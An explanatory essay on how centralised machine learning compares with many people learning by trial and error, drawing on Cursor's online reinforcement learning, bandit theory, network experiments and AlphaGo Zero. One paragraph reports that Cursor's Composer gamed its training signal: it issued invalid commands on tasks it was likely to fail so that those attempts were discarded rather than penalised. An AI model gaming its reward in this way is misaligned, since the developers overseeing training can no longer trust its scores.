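# When centralised machine learning outpaces many people learning by trial and error

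## Two ways of learning from many attempts

People and machines both improve at a task through repeated attempts. An attempt, such as a game of chess, a reaction in a laboratory or a drive across town, is one try at a task followed by some sign of how well it went. In distributed human learning, many people practise separately and share part of what they find through teaching, imitation and records. Centralised learning uses the results of many attempts to update one model, and every copy of the updated model has what was learned. A model here is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them.

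Baking bread at home is an example of distributed learning. Thousands of people bake on the same weekend, and each learns something about flour, water or time. Each baker passes on only a little of this, to a relative or in a written recipe. Some of what they learn is local knowledge, such as the fact that one oven runs hot at the back, which is no use in another kitchen and which people seldom write down. Some is tacit knowledge, a feel for when the dough is ready that the baker relies on but cannot fully put into words.

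The code editor Cursor is an everyday example of centralised learning. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). The company uses the suggestions that programmers accept and reject to adjust a single model, then sends the adjusted model to its users, so suggestions in the afternoon may reflect what other people rejected that morning.

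### How a program learns from attempts

Tab's designers train it by reinforcement learning. They assign a number, the reward, to each action the program can take. The program varies its actions, and the training procedure makes those that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. In Jain's simplified version, the designers want a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25 and is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.25. A model that maximises its average reward will therefore show suggestions above that threshold and withhold those below it, although nobody gives it *p*.

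The rule for changing the weights comes from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and R for the reward that follows. E is an average over attempts, which can come from any number of users. The attempts must come from the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. By the company's own measurements, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative rise, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing fewer bad ones.

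A program can train without waiting for users. In self-play, it learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the supply of games depends on computing power and the opponent improves along with the learner. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* attributes the rapid rise of Go programs to this nearly unlimited supply of data, and warns against expecting similar progress in domains that lack it.

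A simulator is a program that reproduces a task well enough for it to be attempted in software. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, models such as Cursor's Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks, are trained mainly in simulated coding environments. They consider coding much easier to simulate than robotics. The simulation is still imperfect, because the person directing the work is harder to imitate than the computer.

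An automatic check scores an answer without human judgement, as the rules of a game or a program that verifies mathematical proofs can do. It lets attempts run continuously without supervision. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks that in closed systems like mathematics an AI can generate conjectures, test them and learn from the failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

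Any scoring procedure can reward the wrong thing, though, whether the score comes from a proof checker or from users. Composer's engineers at first discarded examples where the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. The engineers then counted invalid commands as failures.

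### Four quantities and an invented example

Four quantities determine how fast shared knowledge grows: the number of attempts per day, the information gained per attempt, the share of lessons that learners keep and pass on, and the knowledge they start with. In the simplest model, shared knowledge after a given number of days is the starting knowledge plus the product of the first three quantities and the number of days.

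In this invented example, 10,000 people each make 5 attempts a day and learn one lesson from each attempt. One lesson in 1,000 reaches everybody else. A centralised system makes 2,000 attempts a day, also learns one lesson from each, and keeps every lesson.

| | People | Centralised system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Lessons per attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Share of lessons that reaches every learner | 1 in 1,000 | all |
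| Growth of the shared stock, lessons per day | 50 | 2,000 |

The system's stock of shared lessons grows 40 times faster than the people's, with one twenty-fifth as many attempts. To keep pace, the people would have to pass on one lesson in 25. If they began with 100,000 shared lessons and the system with none, the system would still catch up in about 51 days.

The example leaves out private skill, which is a large omission. The 10,000 people learn 50,000 lessons a day between them, and nearly all of these are never shared but are still useful to the people who learned them. A baker who knows one oven thoroughly bakes good bread in it, even if no one else learns what the baker knows. If the aim is good performance in 10,000 different kitchens, the stock of shared lessons is the wrong measure.

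It also treats every lesson as new. A system that makes 2,000 similar attempts may learn much the same thing from most of them, while people who aren't in contact rediscover what others already know. Which side wastes more attempts depends on how varied they are.

Lessons also differ in value, and people do not choose at random which ones to pass on. *Limits to Learning* argues that a culture advances because many people try things and the next generation imitates only a select few. One good lesson in 1,000 might be worth more than the other 999. But the selection is imperfect, because the ideas that spread are the ones people are most likely to imitate, and these need not be the most useful.

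### How people accumulate knowledge

Human knowledge outlasts the people who find it because others copy their innovations faithfully, so the group does not slip back to what it knew before. This is usually called the cultural ratchet. *Limits to Learning* goes further, claiming that keeping knowledge between individuals and generations was always the human bottleneck, and that humans and chimpanzees differ little in individual intelligence. A reader objected that some people are much better than others at copying and repurposing ideas, and that intelligence also governs how fast a person learns. One can accept that the ratchet matters without settling that dispute.

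In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) built a small cultural ratchet in an experiment with 80 people, arranged in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, then left a written message for the next player in the chain. The text box started with the message the player had received, which they could edit, extend or delete.

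Players in the first position completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later position added about 1.5 levels on average. The median message grew from two sentences to six. Players who did well made more changes to the message, which is some evidence that better players contribute more of what a group passes on. When a player failed badly at a game that the previous player had beaten, the chain often recovered with the next player because the instructions survived.

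The researchers compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, in roughly the same number of lives. So in simple games, a few sentences passed on nearly everything a player needed from earlier players' lives. But the chains did no better than one person who kept playing. The players in a chain took turns, and nobody combined the findings of several people playing at the same time.

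The design also favoured written messages. Tessler and colleagues point out that the editable message is itself a sort of ratchet, and they do not claim that separate messages written from scratch would have worked as well. Some of the variation from player to player probably reflects keyboard dexterity, which a message cannot transfer. Most trades require more of that kind of skill than these games do.

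### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Hinton thinks the gap between the two ways of sharing is very wide. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he writes that a digital model can run unchanged on any number of machines, but a brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of that brain and dies with it. The only way to pass that knowledge on is for a younger learner to mimic what an older one does, and he calls education "a slow and painful process".

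Digital copies can share what they learn more directly. Engineers place the same model on many machines and give each machine different data. Each copy calculates how much to raise or lower each weight to do better on its own data. The engineers average these proposed changes and apply the average to every copy, which keeps the copies identical for the next round. If three copies propose changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04 to the same weight, all three apply +0.02. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. Two people have no matching set of connections to average, so they have to explain or demonstrate what they know.

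In the abstract for his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", and gives this as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Kalvapalle (2024) reports that this advantage in sharing did much to prompt his worries about the pace of AI.

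The mechanism is sound and in routine use, but the abstract gives no derivation for the "millions". The comparison with "any one person" also favours the machine more than a comparison with a population would, because a population of specialists with libraries itself knows thousands of times more than any one of its members.

A model also doesn't keep every lesson, unlike the system in the invented example. Averaging dilutes what a single copy has found, and Jackson and colleagues describe their training signal as so noisy that they need large batches of interactions to see progress. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers work around this by mixing old material in with the new, which makes each update more expensive.

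### Copies in training and copies in use

Hinton's argument concerns models in training. Most copies that people use no longer learn in this way, because developers fix the weights before release. Praising or correcting a chatbot does not change its weights, as Transformer explains. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is retrieving notes from a separate database. Fixed weights offer some protection, since malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every conversation.

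A million deployed copies can therefore meet a million instructive failures and retain nothing from them. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, raises this problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and tests a remedy. An external memory turns each episode into written rules that the agent can look up later. With two different models, success rates rose as the memory filled and stayed flat without it, although the models' weights never changed. Tablan also had each model read the rules the other had accumulated. Weight averaging does not allow this kind of sharing between models of different design. Sharing written rules is closer to how people teach each other a trade than to Hinton's averaging, although a machine can copy and search the rules much faster than people can.

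Cursor is an exception to the practice of keeping a model's weights fixed. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues were retraining Cursor's Composer model on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The company's own comparison showed modest gains. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

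### Learners that start from other people's work

The two ways of learning are rarely independent, because many systems start from records that people left. Language models first train on human writing, which *Limits to Learning* likens to the imitation by which people absorb their culture. AlphaGo, a Go program, imitated expert moves before it generated its own games. A system can also inherit what another company's model has learned. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot. The months Cursor spent on its own training are therefore a poor measure of how long Composer's skill took to accumulate.

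People also start with prior knowledge. Tessler and colleagues attribute how quickly adults learn new video games partly to what those adults already know about objects and physics. A comparison that counts only from the first attempt gives a learner the benefit of everything that it, or its ancestors, learned before.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

The claim that a machine learns faster than people can refer to several measurements. One is final skill, the level that a learner or population eventually reaches. A program may surpass every human player after a very slow start, so surpassing them does not by itself show how fast it learned.

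Calendar speed is the improvement per day or year, regardless of the number of attempts. Centralised systems often have high calendar speed because they can run many attempts at once. Sample efficiency is the improvement per attempt, and a system can have low sample efficiency while still leading in calendar speed. In the invented example, the people and the system are equally sample-efficient, at one lesson per attempt, and the whole difference in calendar speed comes from sharing lessons.

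Attempts differ in how much computing, energy, equipment and labour they need, and in the damage they can do. Tab makes its attempts while programmers do work they would be doing anyway, whereas a failed laboratory reaction uses up materials and a driving error can injure someone. Hinton grants that digital computers need a lot of energy, and that very low-power hardware modelled on biology would give up the exact copying his argument depends on.

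## What is gained and lost when attempts are pooled

In the invented example with 10,000 people, every lesson was equally useful to everyone. The multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics and computer science, allows a more careful estimate of how much sharing helps. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of the problem to 1933.

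A doctor choosing among several treatments for one illness faces a bandit problem. Each patient is an attempt, and the doctor has to balance testing treatments against giving the one that looks best so far. Regret is the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. If the best treatment cures 60% of patients, and the doctor gives 40 patients a treatment that cures 50%, the expected regret is 40 × 0.1, or 4 cures.

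### What sharing is worth

For one learner with *K* options and *T* rounds, worst-case regret is of order √(*KT*). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains why. When a learner spreads *T* attempts over *K* options, at least one option gets no more than *T*/*K* attempts, too few to tell a success rate of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + √(*K*/*T*). If that option is the better one, the learner loses √(*K*/*T*) in nearly every round, which adds up to *T* × √(*K*/*T*) = √(*KT*).

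If *M* learners each do this separately, their total regret is of order *M*√(*KT*). *Distributed Bandit Learning* (2019) covers the case where *M* learners face the same options and can exchange numbers through a central server. A single learner making *MT* attempts could imitate anything such a team does, so the team's worst-case regret can't be lower than that learner's, which is of order √(*KMT*). Wang, Hu and colleagues designed a procedure that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, and proved that a team that exchanges almost nothing stays at order *M*√(*KT*). The ratio of the two totals is √*M*, so 10,000 learners lose about 100 times less reward if they pool their results.

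Suppose these 10,000 learners have 10 options and 100,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each separate learner has a regret of 1,000, so their total is 10 million, compared with 100,000 for the pool. The average loss per attempt is 0.01 for the separate learners and 0.0001 for the pool. A separate learner would need 10,000 times as many rounds to match the pool's average loss. By this measure, pooling speeds up learning by a factor of *M* in calendar time, but it reduces total regret by a factor of only √*M*.

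The factor of √*M* also compares two different worst cases, so the gain on any particular problem can be well above or below 100. If the best option leads the others by 0.01, about the hardest margin for a separate learner in this example, the pool finds it early and the gain can approach *M*, apart from logarithmic factors. If it leads by only 0.0001, the separate learners will probably never find it, but they lose so little on each attempt that pooling gains almost nothing.

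Wang and colleagues designed a procedure that needs little communication. Each learner first works alone for a short time and discards plainly bad options. The procedure then divides the remaining options among the learners at random. In each later phase, each learner tests its own options and sends the server only its highest average. The server announces the best of these averages, and the learners drop any options that fall too far below it. The permitted gap halves with each phase as the evidence builds up. When there are fewer options left than learners, the server assigns several learners to each option.

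The amount of data sent grows roughly as *M* log(*MK*) and does not depend on the number of rounds. If every learner reported every result to every other learner, it would grow as *M*²*T*. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023) describes a distributed method with the same order of regret as the best centralised one. Its learners send an option's average only when their uncertainty about it has shrunk by a set factor, and the total amount of communication does not grow with the number of rounds.

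These results suggest that the gain comes from exchanging information reliably, and that a central model is only one way to do this. In principle, people could get most of the gain by exchanging a few well-chosen averages. They would have to score their attempts on the same scale, report their failures, and give up a favourite method when the results didn't support it. People often fail to do these things, which programs do by design.

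The √*M* result also assumes that every learner faces the same options with the same average rewards, that messages arrive instantly, and that there are more rounds than learners.

### Late results and results in batches

Results often arrive late. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and will treat other patients in the meantime. Such delays increase regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best single option. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds an amount to the regret when each option has a fixed average reward, but multiplies the regret when an adversary can change the rewards from round to round.

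*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives sharper bounds for a single learner. With steady rewards and a constant delay of *d* rounds, the delay adds regret of about *d* times the average amount by which the options fall short of the best one, regardless of the number of rounds. With adversarial rewards, it adds regret of order √*D*, where *D* is the sum of all the delays.

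For a learner with 10 options, 100,000 rounds and a delay of 100 rounds, the total delay *D* is 10 million and √*D* is about 3,200. Without delay, the regret would be about 1,000. With steady rewards, the same delay would add at most about 100, because each reward lies between 0 and 1. Slow reporting therefore raises regret much more where opponents or markets keep changing than where a fixed physical process decides the result.

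A large pool also makes many attempts before any results come back. If 10,000 learners each wait 100 rounds for their first result, they make a million attempts with no feedback to guide them. Cursor's Tab handles enough requests each day that about 33 million reach the current version during a two-hour release cycle. Those requests are still useful because that version already works fairly well, but none of them benefits from what is learned from the others.

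Some learners get their results in batches. In a clinical trial, doctors may treat a whole group of patients before they plan the next stage. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how regret depends on the number of batches, *B*. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst case is

√*K* × *T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*B*)))

The table leaves out the factor √*K* and the logarithms.

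| Batches | Growth of regret | Value for a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | *T*^(4/7) | about 2,700 |
| 4 | *T*^(8/15) | about 1,600 |
| After every attempt | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from being able to change course once or twice, provided the batches are suitably sized. With two batches, the first should contain only about 10,000 of the million attempts, so that the learner doesn't spend too many on bad options. Gao and colleagues also show that choosing batch sizes along the way is hardly better than fixing them in advance. A laboratory that can look at its results only four times therefore need not fall far behind one that looks after every test, if both run the same number of tests.

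### Places that differ

Pooling can mislead when the same practice has different effects in different places. Suppose many bakeries try the same change to a recipe, and each wants to know how much the change improves its own bread. The true improvement varies between bakeries with standard deviation τ. A single attempt measures a bakery's improvement with noise of standard deviation σ, because flour and weather vary from day to day.

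After *n* attempts, the average of a site's own results has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, which shrinks as the site keeps trying. The pooled average over very many sites contains almost no noise, but it ignores the differences between sites, so its expected squared error for a typical site is τ², however many results it includes. The site's own average is therefore more accurate once *n* exceeds σ²/τ².

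With σ = 10 and τ = 2, the crossover comes at 100/4 = 25 attempts per bakery. Until then, a baker does better to trust the average across all bakeries, and afterwards their own bakery's average. Adding more bakeries doesn't change the crossover.

A site can also combine the two averages, which is called partial pooling. It gives its own average the weight

*w* = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²)

and gives the pooled average the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. If a bakery measures an average improvement of 60 points after 25 attempts, and the pooled average is 50, then *w* is one half and the combined estimate is 55. A new site has no results of its own and uses the pooled average. A site with thousands of results relies almost entirely on its own.

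| Attempts per site | Squared error, own average | Squared error, pooled average | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Partial pooling beats both alternatives on average, but it can give a worse estimate for an unusual site. Suppose a bakery's true improvement is 6 points above the overall average, three times τ. After 25 attempts, partial pooling pulls the bakery's estimate halfway towards the overall average, giving an expected squared error of 10, compared with 4 for the bakery's own average. A baker who has good reason to think the bakery is exceptional should give the pooled average less weight.

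Estimating τ also requires records of which results came from which site. A centre that receives unlabelled results can compute only the pooled average, so it will give every site the same advice. With labelled results, the centre can give each site its own estimate. Or it can publish the overall average and the usual spread, and each site can calculate its own estimate from those and its own results. A baker similarly starts from the oven temperature in a recipe and adjusts it after a few loaves. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much local knowledge never reaches a centre in any form, and where he is right, partial pooling has to happen locally.

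Differences between sites matter even more when learners must choose an option. Suppose a centre imposes the option that is best overall, and each site loses an average of δ per attempt compared with its own best option. Over *T* attempts, a site's total loss grows in proportion to *T*, while the regret of a site that learns separately among *K* options grows as √(*KT*). Separate learning does better once *T* exceeds roughly *K*/δ². With 10 options and a loss of 0.05 per attempt, this happens after about 4,000 attempts per site. A central system avoids the problem if it can learn which option suits which kind of site.

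### Agreeing too soon

Sharing can also do harm when every learner has the same problem. A bandit has a fixed list of options, and a learner can try any of them at any time. Many practical problems have too many possible solutions for that, so people start from a solution they have and change one thing at a time. A baker might find that more water makes the bread worse at the current oven temperature, and that a hotter oven makes it worse with the current amount of water, even though both changes together would improve it. If the baker always returns to the previous recipe after a worse loaf, the recipe stays at a local optimum, which is better than any recipe one change away but not the best overall.

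In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman used a computer model to study people in a network searching for solutions. The simulated people made small changes, kept only improvements, and could copy a neighbour's solution if it was better. In an efficient network, where information reaches everyone in few steps, a moderately good solution spreads quickly and people abandon less developed ideas that might have led to better ones. Lazer and Friedman predicted that people in less efficient networks would find better solutions to complex problems.

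Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this prediction with 180 people who had training in statistics. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem, making 16 competitions in all. Seven trials used groups of 10 and one used groups of 20. Participants chose which variables to include in a model that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. With 14 variables there were 2^14, or 16,384, possible models, and how useful each variable was depended on which others were included.

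In one group of each pair, every member was connected to every other. In the other group, the members formed a ring and could see only the solutions of their four nearest neighbours. The experimenters showed members of the fully connected group only the four best solutions, so that everyone saw the same number. Even in a ring of 10, no member was more than three steps from any other, so information could still spread quickly.

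A competition lasted 15 rounds. In each round, a participant could add or remove one variable in their model, or copy a solution they could see. If a change made the model worse, the software restored the earlier version. Participants earned up to $10, depending on the accuracy of their predictions.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports that fully connected groups led ring groups at first. Their average solution was 69% better after the first round because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best solution available. By the end, the ring groups had a better average solution and a better top solution in all eight trials. Their top solution was 20% better on average, and in four trials it was the best possible one, which the fully connected groups never found.

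Members of the ring groups explored from more varied starting points and found 36% more distinct solutions with the same share of exploratory moves. Eight wins out of eight is strong evidence for this kind of search, even though the groups were small.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil. Each group had 15 rounds, the same number as in the later data-science competitions. People who shared results did better than people who searched independently, and efficient networks did better than inefficient ones. Mason and Watts had designed the maps to reward exploration, which should have helped the inefficient networks. They concluded that the earlier computer models had misrepresented how people behave.

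Differences in how freely people could move between solutions may explain much of the disagreement. The oil searchers could try distant points on the map, so copying a neighbour did not confine their next attempt to the same area. The data scientists could change only one variable at a time, and could not keep a worse solution as a step towards a better one. Brackbill and Centola chose these restrictions to match the theory, and acknowledge that studies that relaxed parts of the theory had reached conflicting results. They also ran simulations in which people sometimes moved at random to worse solutions, and the ring still did better.

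Which network works best also depends on how people copy and on the problem they are solving. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that inefficient networks do better when people copy the most successful person they can see, while efficient networks do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' scores, and found that no single network was best for every problem. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when another answer was equally good.

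The danger therefore seems greatest when a problem has many local optima, learners can take only small steps, and everyone copies the current leader.

### Keeping searches apart on purpose

A centralised system can avoid this problem, even though every copy of its model changes in the same way after each update, because it does not have to act on all its results everywhere at once. The argument that one learner can imitate a whole team applies here too. A central program could run ten searches in separate parts of its memory, pass results between them as slowly as the ring did, and do as well as the ring. Extra information harms a group only through how its members use it, and the designer of a central system can choose the rules for using it.

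The server in Wang and colleagues' procedure does a simple version of this by assigning different options to different learners. Another approach is to delay copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a computer model in which group members can copy each other or combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none of them could reach alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently. In one test, groups collaborated for some of ten rounds and copied for the rest. After even one round of collaboration, fully connected groups beat groups arranged in a line, both on their best solution and on average. According to the paper, copying late let the fully connected groups spread their best solution without settling on it too early.

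Separate searches learn more slowly because each one draws on fewer attempts. If a system divides *M* learners into *G* equal groups that share nothing with each other, worst-case bandit regret rises by a factor of √*G*. Dividing 10,000 learners into 10 groups of 1,000 reduces the gain over learning alone from a factor of 100 to about 32. This can still be worthwhile on a problem with many local optima. If one search has a 20% chance of reaching the best solution, the chance that at least one of ten independent searches reaches it is 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

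That figure assumes the searches are independent. Ten searches that begin with the same model, or learn from the same human records, may all miss the same solution. Programs trained by self-play can share such gaps even after an enormous number of games. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the best of the ten results, which is easy with an automatic check but much harder when people have to judge.

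The case for pooling also depends on how easily attempts can be added. Researchers whose program plays games in software can run ten more searches by buying more computing power. A chemistry laboratory with enough material for 100 reactions would have only 10 for each of ten searches, and might do better to use them all in one.

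## Go and chess: professional play and self-play programs

In Go and chess, software can play an almost unlimited number of games, and people have kept good records of their own. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go professionals have about the best conditions one could find for distributed human learning, since they train under teachers, play each other constantly and study published games.

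In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had started by imitating expert moves, 30 million of them according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with the rules and random moves, and learned only through self-play.

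### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. At the start of training, both outputs are arbitrary.

Before choosing a move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each simulation in the search follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that did well in earlier simulations, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried. At the end of the line, the network estimates the winner, and the search credits that estimate to every move along the way. Moves that keep leading to good positions receive more simulations. Each move's final share of the simulations is usually a better guide than the network's initial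 probability, because it takes the opponent's replies into account.

After the game, the program has two facts about every position in it: how the search divided its simulations among the moves, and who eventually won. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *v* is the network's estimate of the result and *z* is the actual result. For each move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability and π(*a*) is the move's share of the simulations. The first term shrinks as *v* approaches *z*, and the second as *p* approaches π. (A further term keeps the weights from growing too large.) If the network gave a move a 20% probability and the search then used 480 of its 800 simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it runs fewer simulations on poor moves and can look further ahead.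 Its simulation shares then become the next target for the network's probabilities.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same loop. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give the settings for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The program runs 800 simulations per move and trains on batches of 4,096 positions taken from the latest million. After every 1,000 updates, the machines that play the games receive the new network. To keep the games varied, the designers add random noise to the network's probabilities and have the program choose randomly among the better opening moves.

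### Millions of games in a few days

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, ZME Science reported. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol (DeepMind, 2017). After 40 days and about 30 million games, it beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger intermediate version, by 89 games to 11.

The record of professional games is much smaller. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,857,513 decisions that professionals made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021, which comes to about 98,000 games in 71 years. At 19 games a second, AlphaGo Zero played that many about every 86 minutes.

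This comparison counts only recorded games. The database leaves out practice games, amateur games and the hours professionals spend going over positions together, so people made many more attempts than it contains. But the program's earliest games were nearly random, so each one can't have taught it much. People learn far more per game. A professional who played 10 games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, fewer than AlphaGo Zero played in two hours.

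Speed wouldn't have been enough without pooling. If each game took a minute, the program must have been playing over 1,100 games at once. If each of those streams had trained its own network, each network would have learned from only about 4,300 games in three days. In chess, AlphaZero began to favour standard openings after about 25,000 updates. Each update used 4,096 positions, with at most 30 taken from any one game, so reaching that stage required more than 3 million games, provided each position was used only once. The comparison is rough because chess is a different game and, as McGrath and colleagues warn, the timing depends on how often the playing machines get a new network. Still, 1,100 separate learners would probably have finished the three days playing hardly better than at random.

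The score of 100–0 shows that a program can do without human games. But DeepMind had also changed other parts of the design, so human games may not have held the earlier version back.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver, who led the work. He says that over the 40 days the program found all the joseki that people play, which are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. It later dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. Silver was describing his own program in conversation, so "all" may be an overstatement.

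### Whether professionals improved after 2016

If the new joseki were better, professionals who studied them should have begun to play better too. Shin and colleagues tested this with KataGo, a freely available Go program of superhuman strength. For each human decision, KataGo chose its own move in the same position, and the researchers simulated 10,000 continuations to compare the two. Their Decision Quality Index is

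100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo gives a player a 52% chance of winning after its own choice and 49% after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

The researchers took each player's median score for each year and estimated how far each year differed from 1950, using a separate baseline for each player. The yearly effects stayed nearly flat for 66 years, which they hadn't expected, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and strong programs became available to everyone in 2017.

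In a separate comparison of moves before and after that date, the average ordinary move improved by about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning, as estimated by KataGo. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent of the old standard these improvements would add up to about 18 percentage points, at least while the game is still fairly even.

Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if the sequence of moves up to and including it did not appear in their records. Before 2016, novel moves scored on average about 0.6 points lower than other moves, and afterwards only about 0.1 points lower.

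Three checks suggest that professionals had not simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of all the human decisions matched KataGo's choice, but the rise in quality also appeared among the rest. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. So did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

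The finding that players departed from known play earlier held in two more tests. The first counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The second added 600,000 computer moves, dated just before 2016, to the records so that a move copied from a program would be less likely to count as new.

These tests rule out the crudest kind of copying but not looser kinds, and Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. A player might memorise a program's second choice, or a move recommended by a different program, and KataGo would rate it well without having picked it. Joseki are also local, so a player can memorise a corner sequence and use it on a board whose other three corners are unlike anything on record. Moves played in a new position may therefore still be memorised.

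### Problems with the judge and the timing

KataGo, which rates the moves in this study, is itself an AI program. Professionals who train with similar programs will tend to play moves that KataGo rates highly, whether or not those moves win more games between people. KataGo is strong enough to rate moves far more accurately than any person can, although people have beaten it with strategies that it rates wrongly. Its win rates also apply to games in which a program plays the remaining moves, so the best move for a program that can handle the complications may not be the best move for a person.

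The flat trend before 2016 could hide real improvement, because the method measures each player against a personal baseline. If each generation entered the profession a little stronger than the last, and each player then stayed at the same level for an entire career, the baselines would absorb all the improvement and the yearly effects would be flat. One would expect much of human progress to come from new players learning what older ones found out, so the method could miss a large part of it. The jump after 2016 is harder to attribute to the baselines, since it appears within the careers of individual players.

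Shin and colleagues measured the trend only in the first 60 moves, because earlier work had found that people learn from AI mainly in that part of the game. This was a sensible place to look for an effect, but the results are a poor basis for claims about the middle game and endgame. The comparison also lacks a control group of professionals who had no access to the programs. Training methods, online play and the mix of tournaments could all have changed in the same years. The researchers leave to future work whether AI caused the increase in novelty and whether novelty then improved the moves.

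Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a change that began earlier. They measured what they call strategic tension, the degree to which different parts of the board depend on each other. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, placed a stone at random, and recorded how the estimates shifted for every group of stones and every contested area. Groups or areas whose estimates shifted together counted as linked. A position's tension is a single number calculated from all the links (the largest eigenvalue of their matrix), and it is high when many unsettled areas affect one another.

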